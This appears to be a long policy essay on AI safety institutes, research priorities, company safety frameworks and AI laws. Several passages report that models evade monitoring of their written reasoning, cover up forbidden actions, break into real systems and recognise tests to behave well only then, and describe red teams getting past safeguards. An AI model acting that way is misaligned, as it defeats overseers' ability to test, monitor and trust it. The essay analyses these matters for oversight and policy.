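The American counterpart is much smaller and has changed its name twice. It began as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025, the Commerce Department renamed it for the first time and made it the industry's main point of contact in government (MacKenzie, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). It is now NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and tests models under voluntary agreements with developers.

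A letter from House members, published by the advocacy group ARI (2026), gives the centre's yearly budget as $10 million, while the think tank IFP gives it as $15 million. Britain's £66 million is about $88 million. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) describes a request to raise the centre's funding from $11 million to $28 million in 2027, while NIST's laboratory funding would fall by about 14%. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors a bill to establish the centre in law, thinks it needs close to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

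More money would not fix all the US centre's problems. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, reports that the centre has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its research. One director lasted only days in April, and the next resigned after a few months. In June, a letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026) had raised reports of an order to stop publishing test findings.

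The rest are university groups and non-profits. They include METR, which evaluates models, and many academic laboratories that work on safety alongside other subjects.

### What counts of papers show

Counts of papers give a rough idea of how researchers divide their effort among misuse, bias, unreliable output and loss of control. For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI that five companies and six American universities produced between January 2020 and March 2025. They first kept only papers with words such as "safety", "bias" or "evaluation" in the title or abstract, which removed about half. They then used a language model to select the papers that concerned safety or reliability, leaving 1,178, and used a model to assign each of these to exactly one of eight categories based on its title and abstract.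 When several institutions shared a paper, each got credit in proportion to its number of authors.

By this measure, safety and reliability made up about a sixth of the companies' papers and an eighth of the universities'. The companies concentrated on alignment (making a model behave as people intend) and on testing, mostly before release. Universities produced most of the influential work on ethics and bias.

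Strauss and colleagues also searched all the papers for keywords from high-risk areas such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. These areas accounted for only 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities'. After the adjustment for shared authorship, the companies had about 9 papers on medical uses and the universities 53. No paper in either group covered addiction to chatbots or relationships with them, although families had already sued over such cases.

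Counting each paper in only one category affects these results. A paper that tests a model for racial bias in hiring, for example, could count as testing or as bias research, but not both. Strauss and colleagues also left out system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, so they probably missed a good deal of company testing.

For *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched two indexes of mostly peer-reviewed research in November 2023 for papers on AI that used forms of "safe", "robust" or "align". They read the candidates, kept 383 and sorted them by the kind of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as wrong labels in the training data or corrupted inputs. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour, which includes the problem of building a system that won't resist correction. Bias isn't one of their eight kinds of risk, but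 they didn't search for "bias" or "fairness", so its absence is weak evidence that few people study it.

The two sets of categories fit the dangers in question only loosely.

| Danger | Nearest categories in Strauss and colleagues | Nearest categories in Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Privacy and security; part of post-deployment risks | Adversarial attacks |
| Bias | Ethics and bias | None |
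| Unreliable output | Part of testing and evaluation | Noise and outliers; changing conditions |
| Loss of control | Alignment; safety of agents | Undesirable behaviour; lack of control enforcement; lack of monitoring |

"Alignment", for example, includes teaching a model to follow ordinary instructions, which has little to do with loss of control, so neither count can give a reliable percentage for each danger. Papers also differ in how much work they take, since one thorough test of a frontier model for weapons knowledge may need more people and money than a dozen short papers on bias.

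Researchers grouped their priorities differently again in the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, which came out of an April 2025 meeting in Singapore of more than 100 participants from 11 countries. It divides technical research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and monitoring and intervening once systems are in use. All three headings could cover either bias or biological weapons, so they are little help in choosing between them. They do match a difference that Strauss and colleagues found in the companies' research, which included many publications on the first two areas and far fewer on systems in use.

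### How a test leads to a repair

AISI has a red team, a group that attacks a system to find its weak points. In spring 2026 the team tested whether a determined user could get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model, and it found a way past the safeguards in about six hours. The team shares such findings with the companies. "They try to fix it, report something back to us," its leader, Xander Davies, told The New York Times.

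The newspaper doesn't mention a second test of the repaired system. OpenAI's account of earlier work with AISI, on biological safeguards in 2025, describes something closer to a full cycle of testing, repair and retesting. AISI sent more than a dozen reports, and OpenAI responded by changing its product and retraining classifiers. The two then checked the monitoring against attacks that AISI had already found.

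If an old attack fails after a repair, that shows only that the developer has blocked that attack. Timing testers as they search for a new one would be more informative. If the first search took six hours and the next takes 60, the repair has made the system harder to attack in general. If the next search also takes six hours, the developer has probably fixed only one of many weaknesses.

Anthropic has tried to bring this kind of search inside the company. In February 2026 it set a goal of building an internal method that could find ways past its chemical and biological classifiers at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty, which pays people to report flaws. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* page records that the company built an automated system, compared it with bounties that ran between April and September, and completed the goal in October, almost three months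 early. An automated attacker can search every new version of a safeguard, which is an advantage over a periodic contest. However, Anthropic chose the goal, ran the comparison and judged the result itself.

### A change of direction in interpretability

Red teams mostly learn about a model from its answers. Interpretability researchers hoped to break a model into understandable parts and explain how those parts produce its behaviour. In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from that aim over the previous year. The team now favours research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*).

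Researchers have found it difficult to explain fully how a model works, and the need for usable tools has become more urgent. Developers often monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes before an answer. But Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and developers want to find out why.

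Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text have proved more practical, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on them. Lindsey doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced a similar move a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a turn from "ambitious reverse-engineering" towards solving specific problems and measuring progress on them. Two leading teams have changed course, which is fairly strong evidence that regulators shouldn't count on a full explanation of frontier models any time soon.

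*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) warns of a risk in the shorter horizon: a technique that works on present systems but fails on more powerful ones could create a false sense of security. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute object to interpretability and to monitoring written reasoning on the grounds that "detection is not prevention". This is true of a fault discovered after an attack, but it is less persuasive against a monitor that can stop an agent before it acts, provided the monitor is fast and rarely wrong.

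### Whether bias belongs to safety research

In February 2025 the British government renamed the AI Safety Institute (AISI) the AI Security Institute. It announced that the institute would focus on the most serious risks, especially those to national security, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Of the seven research areas that AISI now gives as examples, three concern loss of control, two concern misuse and none concerns bias. The American centre has similar instructions to focus on "demonstrable risks", and NIST's examples of these are cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

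A government institute has good reasons to specialise, since a hundred researchers can't study everything. Testing a model for weapons risks may need secret information that universities don't have, and an engineered epidemic could kill a great many people before anyone learned from it. Anyone with an account can test a model for bias by sending it two résumés that differ only in the name, and other public bodies already enforce the laws against discrimination.

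In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) object to drawing the boundaries of the whole field this way. They propose that a project belongs to AI safety if, and only if, it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and use of AI systems. They observe that many safety researchers would accept this definition and yet treat work on bias, privacy and misinformation as marginal. The boundary influences who collaborates, which research gets taken seriously and whom politicians consult. With the wider definition, people would have to compare efforts to reduce harm on their merits.

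Their argument about who belongs in the field is convincing, but it is less helpful for deciding how to divide funding. Someone who accepts the definition and compares the harms may still choose to spend most of a small budget on pandemics. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh give a more practical reason for keeping the field broad. If the public comes to equate AI safety with preventing human extinction, people who doubt that AI could cause extinction may resist safety measures they would otherwise support.

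Strauss and colleagues argue that concern about such catastrophes, together with commercial motives, has drawn companies towards "speculative future dangers" and away from harm to present users. That criticism was stronger in 2025 than it is now, because AI agents have since broken into real companies' systems. The neglect of present users that Strauss and colleagues measured is a separate problem, which the break-ins do not excuse.

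Another reason to study bias and loss of control together is that both can arise from how models learn. Developers choose the data and the training objective, but they have only weak control over which patterns a model picks up. Language models acquired a prejudice against African American English without anyone intending it, just as Kimi K3.1 Pro acquired hacking skills. Training can also hide a fault without removing it, as human feedback did with that prejudice, and researchers worry that it could hide a dangerous tendency in the same way. Some remedies also overlap. Karvonen and Marks reduced hiring gaps by changing a model's internal activity, which interpretability teams also examine for signs of misbehaviour.

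This argument doesn't apply to every kind of bias. Better control over learning wouldn't have helped with the hospital's algorithm, which predicted costs as its maker intended. Better control wouldn't prevent misuse either, since a model that follows instructions perfectly can also follow instructions from a criminal.

For language models, however, the overlap is large enough that an institute testing for hidden aims before release could probably also test for hidden prejudice with little extra work. If it doesn't, that testing is left to people who usually get access to the model only when it is released. Specialising would do less damage if a body responsible for preventing discrimination had the same early access.

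### Dependence on the companies

Companies hold most of the evidence about how their models behave in use. Strauss and colleagues list conversation logs, reports of safety incidents, fine-tuning data and internal test results. These records could reveal bias or manipulation and help people sue, so a company has a financial reason to keep them private even if its researchers want to share them.

AISI has better access than universities, but it has no regulatory power and can examine only what companies agree to share. Rishi Sunak, who created the institute as prime minister, told The New York Times that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework", but the newspaper reports that AISI's researchers don't receive information about how developers train the top models. AISI itself writes of "privileged access" to companies' development approaches, so the access may vary between companies.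 The institute also keeps much of its research private, partly for security. Some of its staff came from the companies it tests, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, was an early investor in Anthropic who sold his shares after joining the institute.

Some AI companies support outside research. Anthropic has published a dataset for independent research on how people use Claude, and its team works to support others who study the same questions. ABC News reports that OpenAI has urged policymakers to give the American centre more money and backing. A company's own researchers can also change the model when they find a fault, which outsiders can't do. These contributions are useful, but the company still decides which data to release, and outsiders can't tell whether the data it withheld would have changed their conclusions.

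Strauss and colleagues propose graded access instead. University researchers would get limited samples of data with privacy protections, accredited auditors would see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand records. In return, companies would get some protection from liability, as American banks do when they report suspicious transactions. Legislators would have to draft that protection carefully, or it could take away injured users' right to sue.

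Public funding brings its own pressures. In October 2026, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, citing the news site The Information, reported a plan to move three senior officials from the American centre to the White House. Two former officials later told the Associated Press that the administration had asked the centre's leaders to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the administration could soften findings to please the industry, while others hope that closer ties to the president will bring the centre more money. Outsiders have little chance of finding out who is right as long as the centre publishes nothing.

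## How AI companies plan for dangerous capabilities

Because outsiders see so little, much depends on how companies decide whether a model is too dangerous to release. Twelve companies have published safety frameworks that describe how they decide, and some laws now require such documents.

### The parts of a framework

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a framework should contain, borrowing from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The company first identifies a risk, works out how it could lead to harm, and decides how much of the risk to tolerate. Then it chooses a measurable sign of danger, called a key risk indicator, and a measurable sign that its safeguards work, called a key control indicator. If the risk indicator reaches its threshold, the control indicator must reach its own. The company tests both,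 decides what to do, and reviews the decision as conditions change. If it can't make the safeguards good enough, it should stop developing or releasing the model.

Suppose a developer worries that amateurs will use its new model to shut down small water companies. It estimates that 20 groups a year would try, and that a model without safeguards would raise each group's chance of success from almost nothing to 10%. That would mean about two extra shutdowns a year. The developer decides to tolerate one extra shutdown every ten years, so its safeguards have to stop at least 95% of the groups.

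The developer builds a simulated water company and treats two successful break-ins out of ten attempts as the sign of danger. To check the safeguards, it pays 200 testers to spend a week each trying to get the model's help, and requires that no more than 2% succeed. It chooses 2% instead of 5% to leave a margin for error.

The model breaks in three times out of ten, so the rule applies. Eight of the 200 testers (4%) get past the safeguards. The developer estimates that this would cause 0.08 extra shutdowns a year. That is just within its tolerance, but it has promised to keep a margin, so it holds the model back. After it retrains a classifier, only two of 200 testers succeed. With so few successes, the true rate could still be as high as 3.6%, but even that would cause only 0.07 extra shutdowns a year, so the developer releases the model.

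Six months later it reviews the decision and finds that 100 groups a year are now trying. At a 1% failure rate, the safeguards would let through 0.1 shutdowns a year, so the risk has reached the limit even though the model hasn't changed.

The weakest part of this plan is the initial estimate of how many groups are trying. If there were actually 200, and the model gave each an even chance, the developer would have caused one extra shutdown a year, ten times its limit, even though the model passed every test. It also matters whether a safeguard's 1% failure rate is measured per attempt or per tester. If it fails on 1% of attempts, and each attempt is independent, a group that tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting past it.

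Published frameworks seldom give enough information to do this calculation. Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve companies below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Many companies used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic was the first company to publish a policy of this kind, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. The Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 was built on if-then promises. If a model reached a certain level of ability, such as being able to help people make biological weapons, Anthropic would introduce a stricter set of safeguards, which it called an AI Safety Level (ASL). If Anthropic couldn't introduce those safeguards, it would stop training. The company defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above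 mostly blank because it did not yet know what much stronger models would require.

Anthropic hoped that the policy would force its own staff to take safeguards seriously and encourage rivals to copy it. Both happened to some extent. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. In 2024 Anthropic also published a list of its own lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had left out standard techniques for getting the best performance from a model. The second lapse was more serious, because a test that underestimates a model's abilities can make the model look safer than it is.

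The policy had its clearest effect in May 2025, when Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help novices with biological weapons and activated ASL-3. The company had developed its input and output classifiers largely to meet this standard. ASL-3 also required stronger protection against theft of the model's weights, but that same month Anthropic narrowed this requirement to exclude sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee who turns against the company. Anthropic argued that mass misuse was more likely to result from a widely shared trick for getting past the safeguards than from theft. That is plausible, but outsiders have reason to be wary because Anthropic relaxed the standard just as it first had to meet it.

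### Why Anthropic dropped the promise

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, published in February 2026, ended the company's unilateral promise to pause. For each danger, the policy now lists separately what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals' actions and what it thinks the whole industry should do.

Anthropic's own plans can differ widely from what it recommends for the industry. For models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological weapons, the company plans to extend its ASL-3 protections to more uses. It recommends that the industry make a strong argument that even well-funded teams are unlikely to get past the safeguards reliably or cause a catastrophe with stolen weights. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) acknowledges that the company cannot commit to following such recommendations unilaterally.

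Anthropic has replaced the old promise with a published roadmap of nonbinding safety goals, and it grades its own progress on them. It also publishes a risk report every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances.

Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for the change. The first was that its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high either. Slower studies, including a laboratory trial Anthropic supported, gave unclear results and finished after stronger models had come out. The second reason was that governments had acted slowly, and the third was that one company might be unable to meet the highest standards by itself. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that protecting model weights against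 the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

The third reason is the strongest. A promise to do something impossible amounts to a promise to stop, and Anthropic believes that if careful developers stop, less careful ones will set the pace. Ambiguity is a weaker reason for dropping a promise. In May 2025 Anthropic applied the safeguards without knowing whether its model had crossed the threshold. Uncertainty did make it harder to persuade other companies and governments. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive put the commercial argument more directly to TIME, saying it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

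The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change to Anthropic's policy broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Holden Karnofsky, writing in a personal capacity, defended the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He argued that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and that the text had warned it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. But a commenter on the LessWrong copy of his post recalled Anthropic employees saying that the policy was an explicit commitment and that people should hold the company to it. Karnofsky seems right that the text allowed revisions, but the critics also seem right that the policy came across as a firm promise. People who took jobs or supported the company because of that promise will have acted on what its staff told them, and few will have studied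 the exceptions.

In November 2026, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The organisers cited the dropped promise among their reasons. More than 1,000 people have signed, including Nobel laureates, according to the Center's own newsletter, *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

GovAI thought it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to make promises it would not keep, but feared that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

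### What the new policy still requires

Anthropic has revised the policy four times since February and still listed version 3.4, from July, as current on 2 December 2026. Version 3.1 clarified that the company may pause whenever it thinks fit. Version 3.2 gave more power to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees who help choose the company's board. The trust can now demand an outside review of a risk report and must approve the reviewers.

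The policy still promises a delay in two situations. In the first, Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model that can automate AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It would then wait until it could make a strong argument that it had contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. In the second, every competitor with such a model can already make that argument, and Anthropic would have to match their safety before going on. Neither promise covers the case that most worries people, a close race in which at least one competitor is careless.

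The roadmap has a mixed record. Well before the deadline, Anthropic met its goal for an automated system that attacks the company's own safeguards. It postponed part of a project on extreme security from May to September because it moved the staff to other security work, and later said it had broadly achieved the aim. It also retired a goal to ensure that Claude follows its published principles, after meeting some parts less fully than planned. Anthropic explains each change on the same page as the roadmap. It has redacted parts of the roadmap for the public, but its full-time staff can read them.

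Risk reports have exposed at least one serious lapse. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* draws on Anthropic's August 2026 risk report to show that, for eleven months, the classifiers that should block help with biological weapons did not cover these conversations. Contractors are a smaller group than the public and far easier to identify, which limits the danger. Still, the missing safeguard was the very one that the policy had prompted. Outsiders learned of the lapse because Anthropic had to describe its safeguards in a regular report, which is a point in favour of such reports.

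### A threshold that nobody could place

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows how hard it is to apply even a carefully written rule. The company worries that AI could speed up its own development so much that every other danger arrives faster than people can prepare for it. A model meets the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The company as a whole can also meet it if AI capabilities advance at twice the normal pace, plausibly because of automation, and progress seems likely to speed up further.

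Twice the pace means two years of normal progress in one. Suppose that developers normally triple the computing power they use each year and also triple how efficiently they use it. Their effective resources then grow ninefold a year. At twice the pace, they would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year.

In July, Anthropic revised the rule to exclude cases where AI only keeps progress from slowing down. For example, progress might have fallen to half its usual speed without AI, but stayed steady with its help. This would not count, even though AI doubled the pace compared with what would have happened otherwise. The choice is defensible, since the rule is meant to detect a runaway process, but it means a company could depend heavily on AI for its research without reaching the threshold.

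The August risk report put the speed-up at less than a factor of two. METR, which had access to the unredacted version, thought the public version understated the speed-up. Zinner (2026) recounts in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures. In the example above, a factor of 1.97 would mean about 76-fold growth instead of 81-fold, a difference that no measure of AI progress could reliably detect. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

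On 10 November, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what its current models had done. Zinner found the decision in a document for investors, but found no separate announcement on the company's news or policy pages. Acting on a forecast makes sense, because by the time faster progress shows up in test scores, the research that caused it is over. But outsiders can't check the forecast. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers.

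Meeting the threshold calls for ambitious security research, central records of all critical AI development, closer checks on the models' behaviour and externally reviewed risk reports, but it does not oblige Anthropic to stop. On 30 November the company nevertheless paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to Eadicicco (2026), *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The company could therefore still pause after dropping the promise, but this pause covers general release, not training. Customers and rivals also have less reason to count on a pause that the company can start and end at will.

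### How much outside review adds

METR's earlier reviews show that an informed outsider can catch flaws in a company's risk report. Anthropic's first, in February 2026, relied partly on a survey of staff about how they used the models. METR (2026) found that the survey was too small and too crude to be strong evidence about the overall risk, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release. It would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone.

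Anthropic invited this useful criticism, but it also keeps considerable control over the process. When *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed another part of the August report, Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review. It did neither, and METR expects better terms in future. The policy requires a full outside review only when a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and leaves out important information. Even then, Anthropic's chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy make the final decision. The board and the trust must also approve the report if it relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose much of the danger anyway.

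### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind differ

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. A model with "High" ability needs adequate safeguards before release. One with "Critical" ability also needs them during development, since it could be dangerous inside the company. An internal safety group advises the company's leaders, who make the decisions. OpenAI reserves the right to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI says so publicly and judges that relaxing them would not meaningfully raise the overall risk.

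The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets "critical capability levels". The company runs early-warning tests meant to detect when a model is approaching one. If a model reaches a level, staff must document an argument for its safety before releasing it.

The three companies define the danger from automated research in noticeably different ways.

| Framework | Signs that AI is speeding up AI research |
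|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Progress at twice the normal pace and likely to speed up, or models that could replace all its researchers |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | "High": as useful as giving each researcher a good mid-career engineer. "Critical": for example, a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for months |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Progress well above historical rates, or models that could do the work of any of its AI research teams |

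A model that exceeded OpenAI's "High" level might still be well below Anthropic's threshold, so a company's claim that its models are "below the threshold" means little without its definition of the threshold.

The companies also track different dangers. Google DeepMind has a level for harmful manipulation, while OpenAI removed persuasion from its tracked categories in 2025. Anthropic's policy has no separate threshold for cyberattacks, although concern about them led to its most cautious release of early 2026, that of Mythos Preview. The company acted well without a rule requiring it to. This is reassuring about the people who made the decision, but the framework would not have helped outsiders predict it.

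### Scoring what companies promise

Stelling and colleagues of the non-profit SaferAI scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria in December 2025. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

| Area | Median score | Score with every best practice |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
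| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

The gap is largest in governance, which covers matters such as who makes decisions and who checks them. Other industries solved many of these problems long ago, and a company can appoint a risk officer or an internal auditor without a scientific breakthrough. Yet seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Risk analysis has the lowest ceiling, which suggests that the companies can't simply copy one another in this area because nobody has worked out good methods yet.

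The low totals partly reflect a demanding standard. The criteria measure a young industry against practices that other industries developed over decades. They come from an earlier proposal led by Siméon Campos, who is also one of the scorers. Different weights would change the scores, but the specific omissions are harder to dismiss. Most companies had almost no process for discovering dangers that weren't already on their lists. Their measures against loss of control were mostly research plans. Many used phrases such as "may consider" for steps as important as a pause, so nobody could later show they had broken a promise.

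These scores measure what companies promise rather than what they do, so a company that promises a lot and does little would outscore a careful one that writes little down. Also, Anthropic's score is for a policy that it replaced two months later.

### Scoring what companies do

In July 2023 the White House began collecting voluntary commitments from AI companies, such as to test models before release, protect their weights and report their limits. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) scored 16 companies on public evidence that they had kept these commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over half. Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17% and 11 companies at zero.

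A zero here means that the researchers found no public evidence that a company protects its weights. The company may still protect them, since companies have good reason to keep the details of their security secret. They could still let an independent auditor inspect their security and publish the conclusion. Without something like this, outsiders can't tell whether a company has kept its promise.

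The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* covers both what AI companies promise and what they do. In the summer 2026 edition, reviewers graded nine companies, and the best overall grade was a C+. The companies did worst on existential safety, which concerns whether they have a credible plan for keeping control of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

The institute campaigns for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. Because it thinks companies shouldn't build the technology yet, it is unlikely to be impressed by their plans for it. But Stelling and colleagues, using different criteria, also found that measures against loss of control were badly underdeveloped. Anthropic, in its own policy, declines to guarantee the safety of AI that can automate research. There is therefore good evidence that the companies are weak in this area, even if the exact grades depend on the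 institute's judgement.

### Why testing limits planning

The main difficulty is that every if-then rule depends on a test, and better promises would not change that. Tests of knowledge predict real use poorly, as the trial with 153 novices showed. Tests can also underestimate a model, because its users may have more time, better tools or cleverer prompts than the testers, and may find abilities that nobody looked for.

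Tests can also miss rare faults. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one out of every 1,000 real tasks. A tester who gives it 500 realistic tasks has a 61% chance of seeing nothing wrong. If customers then give the model a million tasks on the first day, it will do something dangerous about 1,000 times.

Tests reveal much less if the model can tell them from real use. If it recognises nine out of ten tests and behaves well whenever it does, only 50 of the 500 tasks provide any information, and the chance of seeing nothing wrong rises to 95%. If it recognises all of them, running more tests of the same kind will not help.

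Models can already recognise when they are being tested, as they did with Vohra and Ravikiran's fairness tests, and Bengio and colleagues found that they were getting better at it. This matters even if a model isn't trying to deceive anyone, just as a driver may keep to the speed limit during a driving test without planning to speed afterwards. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that Claude is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but lists among the argument's limitations the possibility that such awareness is more common than the company believes.

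Developers can make tests more realistic, look for signs of test awareness in a model's internal activity, and monitor the model after release. Monitoring avoids the problem of artificial tests, but it reveals a danger only after people have been exposed to it. That may be acceptable for a biased hiring tool that the company can correct, but far less so for a model that helps someone build a biological weapon.

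A company can also treat an unclear result as a reason for caution, as Anthropic did in May 2025. This works while the company can afford the safeguards. But when the only adequate safeguard is to stop, caution over every unclear result becomes very expensive, and the company has a strong incentive to read the results favourably.

Testing may become harder still as AI takes over more of the work. Anthropic warns in its policy that AI systems might one day do much of the research behind a risk assessment, and that reviewers would then have to consider whether the systems had manipulated the evidence. The August report already includes Claude's review of the company's assessment of the risk from Claude. Such a review may find mistakes in the reasoning, but it can't show that Claude is trustworthy, because the review's value depends on Claude being trustworthy.

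## How laws bind AI developers

A company that writes its own safety policy can rewrite it, as Anthropic did when it dropped its promise to pause. A law takes away some of that freedom, and how much depends on what the law requires, who checks compliance, and what the penalties are for breaking it.

### Four legal mechanisms

A disclosure law makes developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The company still decides what is safe, but others can see the decision and hold the company to it. An audit law adds an independent examiner, who compares the company's plans with its conduct. A government with the power of approval or withdrawal can keep a model off the market or order the developer to take it down. Under liability law, a court makes the company pay the people it harmed, and an insurer that may have to cover the bill can insist on precautions beforehand.

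| Mechanism | Example | Who checks | Cost of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure and incident reports | California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act | State officials | Up to $1 million per violation in California, and for a first violation in New York |
| Independent audit | Illinois's SB 315 | An outside auditor | Depends largely on what officials do with the findings |
| Approval or withdrawal | EU AI Act, US export controls | A government | Lost sales, and in the EU a fine of up to 3% of turnover |
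| Liability | Negligence and product law | A court, after someone sues | Damages, up to what the company can pay |

### The state laws

The first American law of this kind is California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, in force since January 2026. Most of its duties apply only to large frontier developers, defined as companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

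Such a company must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. If it changes the framework materially, it has 30 days to publish the new version and justify the change. With each new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how much outsiders took part in them. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular confidential summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. Employees who work on these risks can report dangers to the attorney general, and the company may not punish them for it.

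The law covers only catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property. It does not cover ordinary fraud or bias, though anti-discrimination law covers bias.

SB 53 lets each company choose most of what its framework promises, but fines companies that break those promises. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a company to write "may consider" instead of "will". Stelling and colleagues found many such phrases in companies' frameworks before the law took effect, and SB 53 gives companies no reason to remove them.

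New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It uses the same $500 million revenue threshold and gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of these laws by the think tank CSIS, notes that RAISE has no whistleblower protection. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect in 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

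California also considered audits, but legislators removed them late in the process, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). The state has since passed two laws that prepare for audits. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a register of auditors with standards for their independence.

*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), published by the Governor of California on 18 November, proposes safety standards set by the state and independent testing during training, development and use. Under the proposal, the state could also order an emergency shutdown and cap the use of AI that designs its own successors. These compulsory measures are still only recommendations. Legislators introduced several bills on 7 December, including AB 1. In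 *RTFB*, Mowshowitz (2026) expects AB 1 to bring SB 53 closer to what it should have been at the start.

### The European Union and China

The EU's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025. Every provider must document its model, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of open models are exempt from some of these requirements. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce serious risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk once training uses more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

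A code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out detailed steps for meeting these general duties. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it meets the duties.

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the European market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported that month. The Act requires disclosure and lets the Commission withdraw models from the market, but it does not require the Commission's approval before release.

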